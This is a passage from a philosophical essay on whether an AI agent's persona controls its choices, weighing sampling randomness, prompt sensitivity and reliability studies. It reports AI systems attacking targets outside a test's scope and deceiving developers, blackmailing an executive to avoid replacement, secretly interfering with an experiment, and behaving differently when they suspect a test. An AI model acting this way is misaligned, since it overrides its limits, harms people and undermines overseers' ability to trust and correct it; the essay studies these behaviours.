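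This makes the presence condition too easy to satisfy. Suppose the agent complies when the manager adds a joke to her request. A critic will say that the aversion to fraud was present and made no difference. A defender can reply that the joke changed the persona and removed the aversion. If the defender may say this every time the agent complies, no result could count against the claim that the aversion controls its choices. The persona therefore has to be measured independently of the choice, for instance by reading the model's activations before it begins to answer. If the reading shows the usual aversion and the agent then falsifies the date, the presence condition fails.

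The problem would be smaller if most of the persona came from post-training and the firm's instructions only adjusted it. The weights would then supply most of the aversion to fraud, and the manager's message would be more like an ordinary outside influence. But the success of jailbreaks that assign a different character suggests that a prompt can sometimes override the default one.

### Is the persona only a profile?

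Szigeti's comparison with a burglar's statistical profile may suit a persona better than it suits a company. A company's directors adopt their policy at a meeting, and the minutes record it before anyone acts on it. But if we call the invoice agent averse to fraud only because it has refused fraudulent requests, the aversion is a summary of the refusals and can't explain them.

Some descriptions of a persona only summarize what a model does. Changing a model's personality scores in *Feedback Forensics* would not change its behavior, but steering the model along a persona vector does. The defender therefore needs "persona" to mean an internal state that researchers can change to observe the effects, rather than a score, and has to show that this state matches the trait it is named after. It might not, since the vector for deference made a model ask its user fewer questions.

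List considers a related objection that, because a model may give contradictory answers to different users or prompts, its outputs reflect no stable internal states that could count as beliefs. In reply, he cites the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that although training only rewards a model for predicting text, accurate beliefs might well help it do so, and it could therefore acquire them as a by-product. Whether it has done so is largely an empirical matter. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models have representations of space and time that held up when the prompt varied.

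This is encouraging evidence about beliefs but weaker evidence about values. Text about Paris and Lyon pushes a model to place the two cities consistently because their locations are fixed. Text about fraud comes from auditors, novelists and swindlers, and a model that predicts all of them well needs to represent many attitudes to fraud without favouring any. If the invoice agent has its own aversion to fraud, that aversion probably comes from post-training and the prompt, which select one of those attitudes. Perrier and Bennett wrote in 2025 that behaviour recognisable as an agent's appears only in outputs and that nobody can reliably identify it in activations. Researchers working on persona vectors have since qualified this by finding internal directions that affect conduct, but finding such a direction does not amount to identifying an agent.

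### Other candidates for the controller

Even if something in the invoice agent controls whether it backdates, that something may not be the persona. The whole model might have an aim that it pursues through whichever character it is playing. Or the refusal might depend on a single internal feature much narrower than a character. On List and Menzies' approach, the question has to be answered separately for each system, and different experimental results would favour different answers.

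| Candidate | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| The persona | Weakening the aversion to fraud makes the agent laxer about false dates, inflated expenses and forged receipts alike |
| The whole model | The result stays the same whichever character the model plays, or the model switches character whenever a switch would secure that result |
| A narrower feature | Removing the feature makes the agent backdate invoices, but it remains courteous and still refuses to forge receipts |

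Emergent misalignment is evidence that a shared persona influences many kinds of conduct. If each kind depended on its own feature, bad behaviour trained in one area should have stayed there. But it spread unevenly, which suggests that what we call a persona may be a loose bundle of narrower features.

An aim belonging to the whole model is harder to test for. Suppose the firm's invoice agent and another customer's poet run on the same weights, and both keep recommending the same brand of software. Neither character would explain this, while an aim of the model's own would. But a shared habit of speech could produce the same recommendations without any aim. The evidence for an aim would be stronger if the recommendations continued in new forms when users objected to the old ones, because a habit would not adapt in that way. In a case like the one Marks and colleagues describe, where a model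 switches characters to hold its users' attention, the persona would explain the style of a reply and the model's aim would explain its purpose.

If a narrower feature turned out to control the choice, it would matter what the feature responded to. If it reacted only to the word "backdate", it would be a reflex. The agent would refuse to explain what backdating is, but would enter a false date if the manager avoided the word. List requires that the difference-maker be one of the agent's intentional states, and a reflex isn't one. But suppose the feature became active whenever someone asked for a date that the agent had reason to think false, however they worded the request, and stayed inactive when the manager was correcting a genuine error. It would then look much more like an intention not to falsify dates, and the agent could have control through it even if its wider character were incoherent.

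A feature and a persona may also both be causes. Suppose that any one of three features could sustain the aversion to fraud, so that the agent would still refuse if researchers removed one of them. The aversion would then meet the absence condition, but none of the three features would. If only one feature could sustain the aversion, removing that feature would remove the aversion too, and both would meet the condition. In a company, this second result could shift all the responsibility from the group to its members. With the invoice agent, we would only learn what its aversion to fraud consists in, because a feature isn't another agent who could take the blame.

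### Why boiling water is not in control

None of these findings would by itself establish control. The water's boiling programs for the crack in the flask. As Szigeti notes, it also satisfies the counterfactual test, since the glass would not have cracked without it, yet nobody concludes that the water controls the glass. Similarly, an account of relevance can show that the aversion to fraud belongs in an explanation of the refusal without settling whether the refusal was anyone's choice.

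The water lacks agency. List defines an intentional agent by three features: it has states that represent how things are, it has states that represent how it would like them to be, and it can act on its surroundings to bring the two closer together. If the invoice agent represents a date as false, its answer should change when the manager produces a delivery note from 29 December. If it has the goal of keeping the accounts true, it should pursue that goal differently as circumstances change, refusing one request, asking for a document in response to another and perhaps pointing out an error that nobody asked about. Its tools let it act on the accounts. Defenders of the invoice agent can look for these features after establishing that its aversion makes a difference, which avoids the circularity that Szigeti finds in the defence of groups.

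The definition alone would include too many systems. A thermostat represents the temperature, has a target and switches the heating on. A chess computer represents the board and picks the move that scores best. List thinks we shouldn't attribute free will to either, because we can explain what they do just as well without mentioning choice. For the chess computer, such an explanation is a function from each position to the next. He proposes attributing free will only when treating a system as a choosing agent gives a clearly better explanation. He takes the success of such an explanation as evidence of agency, not as its definition, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself.

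A language model is also a function from a text to the probabilities of the next token. That description is complete, but nobody could use it to predict whether the agent will backdate an invoice, whereas "it is averse to fraud" gives a usable prediction in a few words. List suggests that if a system is so complex that we can't in practice explain it without referring to intentions, we have the same grounds for calling it an agent as we have with human beings.

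The role-play account of personas complicates this. An actor's lines may be predictable in practice only from his character's ambitions, but we needn't suppose that he shares them. Similarly, we might need to refer to a bookkeeper's values to predict the invoice agent's replies, even if those values belong only to a character the model is playing. The comparison is less persuasive once the agent has access to the firm's accounts, because an agent playing an embezzler can move real money, which an actor in the same role does not. If a character's aims guided what the agent did with that money, through long tasks and unexpected obstacles, it would be hard to say what more the agent would need in order to have those aims itself.

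## Does random sampling defeat control?

Even if the invoice agent's aversion to fraud influences its choices, the software still picks each token partly at random. How much this threatens the agent's control depends on how much the randomness affects its choices, and on whether a choice that involves chance can still be up to the agent.

### Why answers differ at temperature zero

Identical prompts often produce different answers even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because rounding drops the 0.1, but evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

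The order in which a language model adds numbers depends on how many requests the server is processing together. A busy server splits up the sums differently, which produces slightly different scores. When two tokens are almost level, this can change which one scores higher. In rare cases, the invoice agent's answer could therefore depend on how many other customers were using the supplier's servers at that moment.

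The lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the lab rewrote the routines so that the number of requests no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate test, the new routines raised the processing time from 26 seconds to 42.

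Engineers can also make sampling repeatable at temperatures above zero. A computer usually gets its random numbers from a formula that starts with a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same series. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that makes output repeatable by letting users attach a seed to each request.

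Once the rounding problem is fixed, the weights, prompt, settings and seed together determine every word. The draw is then random only in the sense that people who don't know the seed can't predict it. The worry about control remains, because the seed isn't one of the agent's beliefs, goals or intentions. If the agent refuses with seed 41 and complies with seed 42, its refusal depended on an arbitrary number, and fixing the seed at 41 only hides this.

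### Different words and different acts

The Feynman texts first diverged over wording, since Queens is part of New York City. Variation of that kind leaves an agent's control alone. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the two kinds of variation separately. Their outcome consistency depends on whether repeated attempts at a task have the same result. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, its score for that task is

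$$(2p-1)^2$$

This score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Their trajectory consistency measures whether the agent takes similar steps each time. One version compares how often each kind of step occurs, and the other compares the order of the steps.

In one run, for example, the invoice agent might open the invoice, check the delivery note and refuse. In another it might check the delivery note, open the invoice and refuse. The two runs score 1 for the frequency of their steps, one third for the order and 1 for the outcome. Only the outcome score bears directly on whether the agent controls what happens to the date.

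Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall reliability score also covers how well an agent tolerates faults and rewording and how well it predicts its own failures, so the finding isn't specifically about randomness.

How an agent reaches a result can vary a great deal while the result stays the same. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, built a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and the median about 15 hours. Twelve successes don't prove that it would always succeed, because a model with a 78 per cent chance on each attempt would succeed every time in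 about one of every twenty sets of 12 attempts.

### How often the result changes

Most agents are less steady than this. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports repeated runs of several agents on the same 50 tasks under the same conditions. Results varied on 18 per cent of the tasks for the steadiest model, GPT-Sol, and on 46 per cent for Sonnet, so the variation depends on the agent as well as the task.

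In a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 19.3 per cent of its runs. If it had had the same 19.3 per cent chance on every task, it would have passed all five runs on only about 0.03 per cent of tasks. It did so on 12 tasks, or 13.8 per cent. It passed another 12 tasks on some runs but not others, and its score on the median task hardly changed between runs, so the variation between runs was concentrated in a minority of tasks. Differences between tasks accounted for 78 per cent of the variance in scores, and differences between runs of the same task accounted for 22 per cent.

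The measured rate of variation is unsteady. Sonnet's results varied on 25.3 per cent of the 87 tasks in one round of testing. In a second round, with the same configuration and 50 of the same tasks, they varied on 46 per cent. At the first round's rate, about 13 tasks in a random selection of 50 would have varied, but 23 did.

These studies measure success, which can vary even when an agent's choice doesn't, since an agent can attempt the same thing every time and sometimes fail. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates three possible sources of inconsistent results: chance in the decoding or the environment, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the strategy an agent adopts. Differences in strategy are the closest of these to differences in choice, although chance in the decoding may produce them.

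### GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks

Evidence about choices that matter morally is scarcer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the scope of a simulated security test more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra's methods included inventing identities to deceive developers and using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

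The 29.2 per cent figure may not be the chance that one agent, in one situation, does wrong. Help Net Security does not give the number of runs or confirm that they all used the same set-up, and AISI used at least two versions of the instructions. After AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the testers first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts.

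The situation also changed within each run. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. It was therefore soon responding to different text in runs where it asked than in runs where it didn't, so the 29.2 per cent probably combines chance with differences in circumstances. Another AISI exercise spread its 122 runs across seven models and two simulated networks, which left an average of only about nine runs for each combination.

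The attacks are unlikely to come from random sampling alone, because one model completed them in more than a quarter of its runs and another never did. AISI's main reservation is that the models may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. If so, some of the variation between runs would be a response to those signs rather than chance.

### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

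Keshet thinks no variation of this kind could amount to choice. He argues that responsibility requires an agent that commits itself to what it does, and that commitment requires mental states that mean something to the agent itself and an ability to regard its actions as its own. He denies that language models have either, and he adds that sampling can't supply them because randomness brings "indeterminacy, not authorship". A model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. He says the same of models that write several candidate answers and select one, because they select by likelihood, consistency or someone else's scoring rule.

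Keshet is right that sampling doesn't give an AI agent the freedom to do otherwise, just as a roulette wheel doesn't choose among its 37 possible results. But this doesn't show that randomness destroys control. By Keshet's standards, an agent that used greedy decoding and refused every false date would also fail, for lack of meaning and ownership. He also says that free will depends on responding to reasons and owning one's actions, not on whether events are determined. A system that did both could therefore sample its words and still be free on his account. His case against AI agents rests mainly on his claims about what they understand, and depends little on sampling.

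Keshet says that sampling plays no part in training and comes in only when the finished model is used, but this supporting claim is wrong about many current models. It is true of pre-training, where the model predicts each word of a human-written text from the words before it. But in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers by sampling, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on maths problems, with sampled answers up to 4,096 tokens long. When the probabilities used to write the answers differed slightly from those used in the training step, performance collapsed partway through unless the researchers corrected for the difference. When the two matched exactly, training ran smoothly without a correction.

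This affects what an agent's probabilities mean. After pre-training, they are roughly an estimate of what a human writer would put next. After reinforcement learning, they also reflect which of the model's own answers scored well. If developers rewarded the invoice model's sampled refusals and penalised its sampled compliance, its high chance of refusing would come from the training on its own earlier choices. Keshet could answer that the reward came from outside, and that a rat can learn to press a lever for food without committing itself to anything. That is reasonable, but it concerns where the disposition came from and what it means, and it would apply equally to a model that never sampled again.

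### Perrier and Bennett on consistency

Perrier and Bennett treat randomness as one of the "pathologies" of language model agents. They object that it may leave us unable to say there is an agent at all, which is different from objecting that a random agent makes no choices. One of their conditions is persistence, meaning that an observer could recognise the same agent in separate instances from how it behaves. If the same prompts and supporting software lead to quite different outputs, the supposed agent may have been only the model's random output. They add that lowering the temperature has mixed results, and that putting earlier exchanges in the prompt leaves the output probabilistic.

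This objection is serious for an agent that refuses half the time. It has less force when the odds are lopsided, because an observer can recognise a stable rate of refusal. Suppose the invoice agent refuses 97 per cent of requests for a false date, and the same model with another persona refuses 20 per cent. An observer who doesn't know which persona is running sends five requests and guesses the careful one if the agent refuses at least three. She will be right 99.97 per cent of the time when the careful persona is running and 94 per cent of the time when the other is.

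Perrier and Bennett also use "consistency" for agreement between an agent's actions and its intentions. Recognising the agent by its rate doesn't establish consistency in this sense. If an agent that supposedly intends to keep the accounts accurate falsifies them in three runs out of a hundred, anyone who says it has control still has to explain how those runs are compatible with that control.

### Replaying a decision

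Philosophers debated much the same problem about humans before language models existed. Peter van Inwagen imagines a woman, Alice, who has to choose between telling the truth and lying, and tells the truth. God then returns the universe to its exact state just before her choice and replays events many times. If nothing determined her choice, she will lie in some of the replays, and the proportion will settle, perhaps near one half. Someone waiting for the next replay could then say only that Alice has a 50 per cent chance of lying. Van Inwagen finds it hard to avoid the conclusion that what she does is a matter of chance and so isn't up to her.

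Alfred Mele presents the worry by comparing two possible worlds that match in every detail until the moment of decision, including the agent's character, reasons and deliberation. The agent decides well in one and badly in the other. Since nothing about her beforehand explains the difference, it looks like luck. Mele doesn't conclude that nobody is free. One reply he develops is that people's earlier decisions affect how likely they are to decide well later, so they can bear some responsibility for their current odds.

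Nobody can replay Alice's decision, but engineers routinely replay an AI agent's by restoring the weights and the prompt and sending the request again. If they also restore the seed, and the server's rounding is the same, the agent repeats its answer every time, and van Inwagen's argument doesn't apply because nothing was left to chance. If they let the seed vary, the agent's answers vary too, and it is in Alice's position. It would be strange if the agent's control depended on which of the two experiments the engineers happened to run.

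### Chance at one level and not at another

List offers a way to accept both results by distinguishing what is possible given a system's complete low-level state from what is possible given its state as an agent, meaning its beliefs and goals. Many low-level states correspond to the same beliefs and goals, so the low-level state may leave only one outcome open while the agent's state leaves several. The invoice agent's low-level state includes the seed and determines its answer, but the fact that it is averse to fraud and faces a request to backdate does not.

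The distinction lets List keep his requirement of alternative possibilities, because a system can have deterministic hardware and still have real alternatives as an agent. The source of the randomness therefore doesn't matter, and replacing the seeded formula with a detector of radioactive decay wouldn't give the agent any more alternatives.

List also denies that free will requires unpredictability. He prefers not to drink alcohol, so his friends can predict what he will order at a restaurant, but the order is still his choice. By the same reasoning, an agent that refused every false date would have no less control than one that refused only sometimes, and most people would say it had more.

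List's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a computer's determinism rules out choice, but it doesn't answer the luck objection, and in one way it strengthens that objection. On List's account, the agent has alternatives because its beliefs and goals can be the same whichever outcome follows. But then those beliefs and goals can't fully explain which outcome did follow. List notes that people who ask why an agent did something usually want to know why it did that *rather than* something else. When the invoice agent refuses, its aversion to fraud is a good explanation of why it refused rather than complied, since the aversion made refusal much more likely. If the agent complies, the aversion doesn't explain why it did so rather than refuse.

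### An agent that refuses 97 times in 100

List's test for control rests on two "would" statements: the agent would refuse in similar circumstances with the aversion, and would not refuse without it. The two personas described earlier give these figures, if the software makes each run independently of the others:

| | Careful persona | Other persona |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a single request | 97% | 20% |
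| Refuses all of 20 requests | 54% | practically 0% |
| Refuses in at least three of five runs | 99.97% | 5.8% |

Taken strictly, both statements are false. The careful agent complies in 3 per cent of runs, and runs that differ only in their seed are about as similar as circumstances can be. The other persona, which lacks the aversion, still refuses a fifth of the time. But a test this strict would also rule out almost everyone's control over almost everything, since even a clerk who intends to enter the right date will sometimes hit the wrong key.

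The natural repair is to replace "would" with "would probably". If *F* is the aversion and *G* is a refusal, the two conditions become

$$P(G \mid F) \ge 1-\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(G \mid \neg F) \le \delta$$

where ε and δ are the amounts of slippage we are willing to tolerate. Setting both to zero demands the same result in every run, as the strict statements do. The careful agent passes if ε is at least 0.03 and δ at least 0.20. An aversion that raised the chance of refusal only from 1 per cent to 20 would matter a good deal, but the agent would still usually comply.

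These figures imply that between 18 and 21 per cent of the careful agent's refusals would also have happened under the other persona with the same seed, however the two personas' draws line up. The aversion therefore made the difference in about four out of five refusals.

The theory doesn't specify how small ε has to be. A 3 per cent failure rate would be excellent in an agent that sorts junk mail but alarming in one that keeps a company's books. The stakes seem relevant to whether the company should rely on the agent, but less obviously to whether the agent is in control. The simplest view is that this control, like a group's, comes in degrees and doesn't begin at any particular value.

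The degree of control also depends on what we take the agent to be controlling. If an agent has a 97 per cent chance of refusing each request for a false date, and managers make twenty such requests in a year, the chance that it refuses all of them is 0.97²⁰, or 54 per cent. So the agent has good control over each refusal but poor control over whether the year's accounts contain a false date. The study of computer-use agents applies the same reasoning when it measures the chance of succeeding at a task *k* times out of *k*, which is harder than succeeding once.

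The firm can make a false date less likely by running each request five times and acting on the majority. A false date then gets through only if at least three runs lapse, which happens about once in 3,900 requests. The chance of a year without a lapse rises to 99.5 per cent. Voting also brings the agent close to meeting the strict statements from both sides, because under the other persona the majority would refuse only 5.8 per cent of the time. The improvement comes from the software that counts the votes, so the better control belongs to the whole system and not to the model alone.

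Voting works only if the lapses come from the random draws. The same 3 per cent lapse rate could also arise if 3 per cent of the manager's possible phrasings always made the agent comply and the others never did. All five runs on one of the bad phrasings would then lapse, and the vote would change nothing. Sonnet's results varied more between tasks than between runs, which suggests that repetition would often correct only the smaller part of an agent's unreliability. An engineer can tell the two kinds of lapse apart by sending the same prompt many times with different seeds.

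### Whose act is a lapse?

When the invoice agent falsifies a date, the falsification may be something it did or something that merely happened in it, like a spasm. *A Pathology of Group Agency* (Rachar, 2024) describes a third possibility. Freud once knocked over his inkpot after his sister had hinted that she would buy him a better one, and he concluded that his wish for the new one had caused the accident. Rachar calls this an activity. Freud did it and it served one of his ends, but he didn't do it autonomously, as he would have if he had decided to break the inkpot.

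Rachar argues that groups have activities too. His example is the Proud Boys, a far-right organisation whose leader formally disavowed the 2017 Unite the Right rally in Charlottesville three months before it took place. Members still attended, and one associate took part in a brutal assault there. Rachar says the group explicitly programmed against this but implicitly programmed for it, because the members it admitted, the places it met and the discussions it encouraged made it probable.

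The invoice agent's lapses partly fit this description. Its weights, prompt and temperature create a nearly even chance that a false date will enter the accounts over twenty requests, although the agent objects to false dates almost every time. But Rachar also requires that the members who act reason from the group's own attitudes. Even if the man who committed the assault also followed his boxing gym's ideas about how to fight, that wouldn't make the gym a participant in the rally.

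A model has no members, so the nearest equivalent is the text it writes before the lapse. If the agent reasons that the manager knows the delivery date best and that a helpful assistant corrects clerical errors, it is acting on aims it really has, much as a rogue member does. If it garbles a digit, the false date is more like a spasm. According to Punto Informatico, GPT-6 Astra justified some of its attacks by saying that they weren't dangerous or that nobody had forbidden them. Those runs resemble the rogue member's case if the stated reasons helped to produce the attacks.

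Rachar doesn't think groups are responsible for all their activities, because a group may not know what it is programming for. But once a pattern has emerged, the group should expect it to continue, and can change its rules, discipline or membership. He accepts that agents can sometimes be responsible for a single lapse if they could have foreseen it. An AI agent usually can't respond to a pattern in this way. It doesn't remember its other runs unless the firm supplies the logs, and it can't alter its own weights or temperature. The firm and the model's supplier can do these things, so much of the responsibility for a recurring lapse falls on them, even if each lapse is something the agent does.

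An erratic human judge is a closer comparison for a single lapse. Suppose she hears a hundred nearly identical bail applications, grants 97 and refuses three for no reason that she or anyone else can identify. She still made those three rulings. She read the files, considered the same points as in the other cases and signed the orders, and the defendants would appeal against them as her decisions. Her inconsistency casts doubt on whether the rulings are fair, but it doesn't make them accidents. The comparison supports the claim that the invoice agent controls its choices only if the agent also assesses the request in some way when it lapses. A court can also show the judge all hundred rulings and ask her to explain them, which gives her a chance to correct herself that the agent rarely gets.

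### Responsibility for the odds and for the outcome

If the two copies of the invoice agent that gave opposite answers to the same request both had the careful persona, each had a 3 per cent chance of doing wrong. They deserve the same verdict if we judge agents by that risk, since the one that refused was just lucky. If we judge them by what they did, only one is at fault, and the difference between them is the kind of luck that troubles Mele. People disagree in the same way about two equally careless drivers when only one hits a pedestrian.

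In this example the persona clearly controls the odds, since changing it moves the chance of refusal from 20 to 97 per cent. Over many requests, the share of refusals becomes nearly certain. In 10,000 requests at 97 per cent, it would almost always fall between 96.5 and 97.5 per cent. Control over a single outcome depends on the odds, so it is strong for the careful persona and very weak for one that refuses half the time.

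The distinction matters more for blame than for praise. The careful agent's refusals are usually due to its aversion to fraud, so it seems fair to credit it with them if it meets the other conditions of responsibility. Its lapses happen despite that aversion. To hold the agent responsible for a lapse on List's account, we would have to find some other state of the agent that made the lapse likely, such as an eagerness to please the manager. Researchers could test this by weakening the eagerness and seeing whether the 3 per cent lapse rate fell. If it fell to almost nothing, the lapses would be attributable to the agent in much the same sense as the refusals. If it stayed the same no matter what they changed in the agent's character, the lapses would look like noise.

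A defender could add that 97 refusals in the same circumstances are good evidence that the agent could have refused on the other three occasions. We reason this way about people. If someone nearly always resists a temptation, we think she could have resisted it on the day she gave in. Van Inwagen's sceptic will reply that being able to refuse is not the same as being able to ensure refusal, and that nothing in the agent's character ensured refusal in those three runs. That is true, but nothing in its character ensured refusal in the other 97 runs either. A sceptic who denies on this ground that the agent controls its lapses must also deny that it controls its refusals, and must say the same of any person whose good conduct is very likely but not certain.

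## Does sensitivity to small prompt changes defeat control?

Asking the invoice agent the same question several times and following the majority corrects for chance, but not for an answer that depends on the phrasing. Perrier and Bennett call this dependence semantic sensitivity, and argue that subtle cues in a text can alter an agent's goals, reasoning and plans. Whether this sensitivity counts against control depends on the kind of change made to the prompt.

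Changing the format, reordering the options and paraphrasing the request are irrelevant changes. Attaching a delivery note from 29 December is a reason-giving change. A role-assigning change tells the model who it is, for example by replacing "you are a careful bookkeeper" with "you are a fixer who gets things done".

An agent that controls its choice should ignore irrelevant changes to its prompt and respond to reasons. How it should respond to a new role is less clear, because some roles carry duties and others only change how it speaks.

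### Irrelevant changes

Prompt format had large effects on earlier language models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied only details such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation around a question. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model of the time, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. The sensitivity remained when they used a larger model, added worked examples or trained models to follow instructions.

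That work measured whether models answered test questions correctly. Oh and Demberg (2025) later found, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, that moral judgements are also sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to shift models' answers. Oh and Demberg concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models could not be upheld.

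In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) first gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and several models. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger preference for doing nothing than the people did. In a second study, with 474 people, they reworded the dilemmas and found that most models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no".

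A bias towards inaction is a different fault from a bias towards answering "no". If an employee is deciding whether to report a colleague's fraud, a model that prefers inaction will say no to "Should I report it?" and yes to "Should I keep quiet?", so its advice is the same both times. A model that leans towards the word "no" will say no to both questions, so its advice will depend on which one the employee asks. Cheung and colleagues found both biases again in everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

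In the final study, which compared versions of Llama 3.1, the version fine-tuned for chat had both biases and the pre-trained version had neither. This is awkward for the view that an agent's control lies in its persona, because developers also give a model its default character during fine-tuning.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on twenty dilemmas with ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The usual check is to flip the question from "do you approve?" to "do you oppose?". But "yes" is a verdict, a word and a position on the page, so a flip alone can't show which of them changed the answer. Huang varied them separately and found that the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the word and its position. Several of the newest models showed almost no effect when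 the question was flipped, but the flip had concealed an attachment to a verdict of up to 0.42 on Huang's scale.

Some of this sensitivity affects only how a model reports its judgement. Huang also had models state their decisions in free text, which a separate model then transcribed. These positions agreed well with those from an independent graded scale (median correlation 0.87). This supports the claim that a chatbot controls its choices more than it supports the same claim about the invoice agent, because the agent changes the accounts through instructions to tools, which also have fixed formats. If a format affects which instruction the agent sends, it also affects the accounts.

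Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, varied what would happen if the person in the dilemma did nothing. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer, and she is with a friend who knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend is waiting for her word, and the model says whether she should ask him to kill the deer. In the other, he is about to kill it, and the model says whether she should stop him. Answering "no" leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it die in the second.

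Eight models answered "no" twice in 6.3 to 55.0 per cent of 218 such pairs. Larger models did so less often. The rate for Llama 3.1 was 49.1 per cent with 8 billion parameters and 11.0 per cent with 70 billion. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it answered "yes" twice, which is just as inconsistent, in 22.7 per cent of pairs.

These rates probably overstate the inconsistency. Lee and colleagues kept only the dilemmas on which a panel of simulated philosophers disagreed, and the rate averaged about 12 per cent on the discarded ones, compared with 30 per cent on those they kept. "No" also meant inaction in both versions, so a model that was merely biased towards the word would look like one that preferred to do nothing. And a person who thinks we are more responsible for what we do than for what we allow could say "no" twice without contradicting herself.

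Researchers can now distinguish several kinds of sensitivity that a single accuracy score would have combined in 2023. Larger models in the same family do better on at least one of them. None of the studies suggests that irrelevant wording has stopped affecting models' answers.

### Changes that give a reason

An agent that ignored every irrelevant change to a prompt might also ignore relevant ones. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested ten small and medium-sized models on 90 dilemmas, with and without a ranked list of rules. One list put harm to humans above harm to animals, and harm to animals above harm to robots. Such a list gives an agent a reason, because it states its operator's priorities.

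All ten models followed the rankings better when given them, but only by 0.013 to 0.050 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the list, models corrected a wrong choice in 47 to 60 per cent of cases and stayed wrong in another 14.0 to 27.4 per cent, depending on the model. It is odd that so many corrections improved the score so little, but presumably most of them concerned low-ranked rules, which carry little weight.

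More than 90 per cent of the time, all ten models would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. But nine of them usually declined to push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, even when given a ranking that required it. Singh and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which they think taught models to avoid anything resembling direct harm. But many people also see a moral difference between the two cases, and an agent that refused to push because of that difference would be responding to a reason, though not the operator's. The researchers measure how well an operator can steer a model, so a perfectly obedient agent would get full marks even though it might have no control of its own.

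Command-R 7B's choice in a fire is harder to excuse. The model had instructions to treat harm to humans as worse than harm to robots, but it chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four prototype robots. It repeated the rule and then used it to justify doing the opposite, arguing that the robots could rescue people in future.

The reasons can also be bad. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave 16 models the job of overseeing a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive was having an affair and could use this to blackmail him. The researchers varied whether the company planned to replace the model and whether its aims conflicted with the model's instructions.

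When there was neither a threat nor a conflict, no model misbehaved. Either one led some models to misbehave. With both, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96 per cent of runs. Llama 4 Maverick did so in none, though a small addition to its prompt raised the rate to 12 per cent. We can't tell much from an addition's size about what kind of change it is. For example, "The goods left on 29 December" is short, but it gives the invoice agent a good reason to act differently.

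Blackmail that appears only when there is something to gain from it looks more like the pursuit of an aim than a reflex. The models also acknowledged the ethical objections but went ahead, and they often disobeyed direct orders not to behave this way.

In a further experiment, Anthropic had Claude first decide whether the scenario was a test or real. Claude behaved worse in the runs where it concluded the scenario was real. If concern for the executive had been guiding it, we would expect the reverse, since blackmail in a test harms nobody. Claude may have behaved better when it thought someone was checking, which would be a response to a reason, though not an admirable one. But the researchers did not assign these conclusions to the runs, so whatever led Claude to suspect a test may also have made it more cautious.

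Tests on more recent agents don't clearly repeat this pattern. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times through each simulated scenario. In one scenario, where the agent had objected to an experiment its laboratory had decided to run, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs, secretly in 11 of them. It interfered secretly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, and in 4 of the other 8. These samples are too small to show an effect in either direction, but there is no sign that the suspicion made it behave better. Ten of the other models never interfered secretly in their 200 combined runs, so the choice of model mattered much more.

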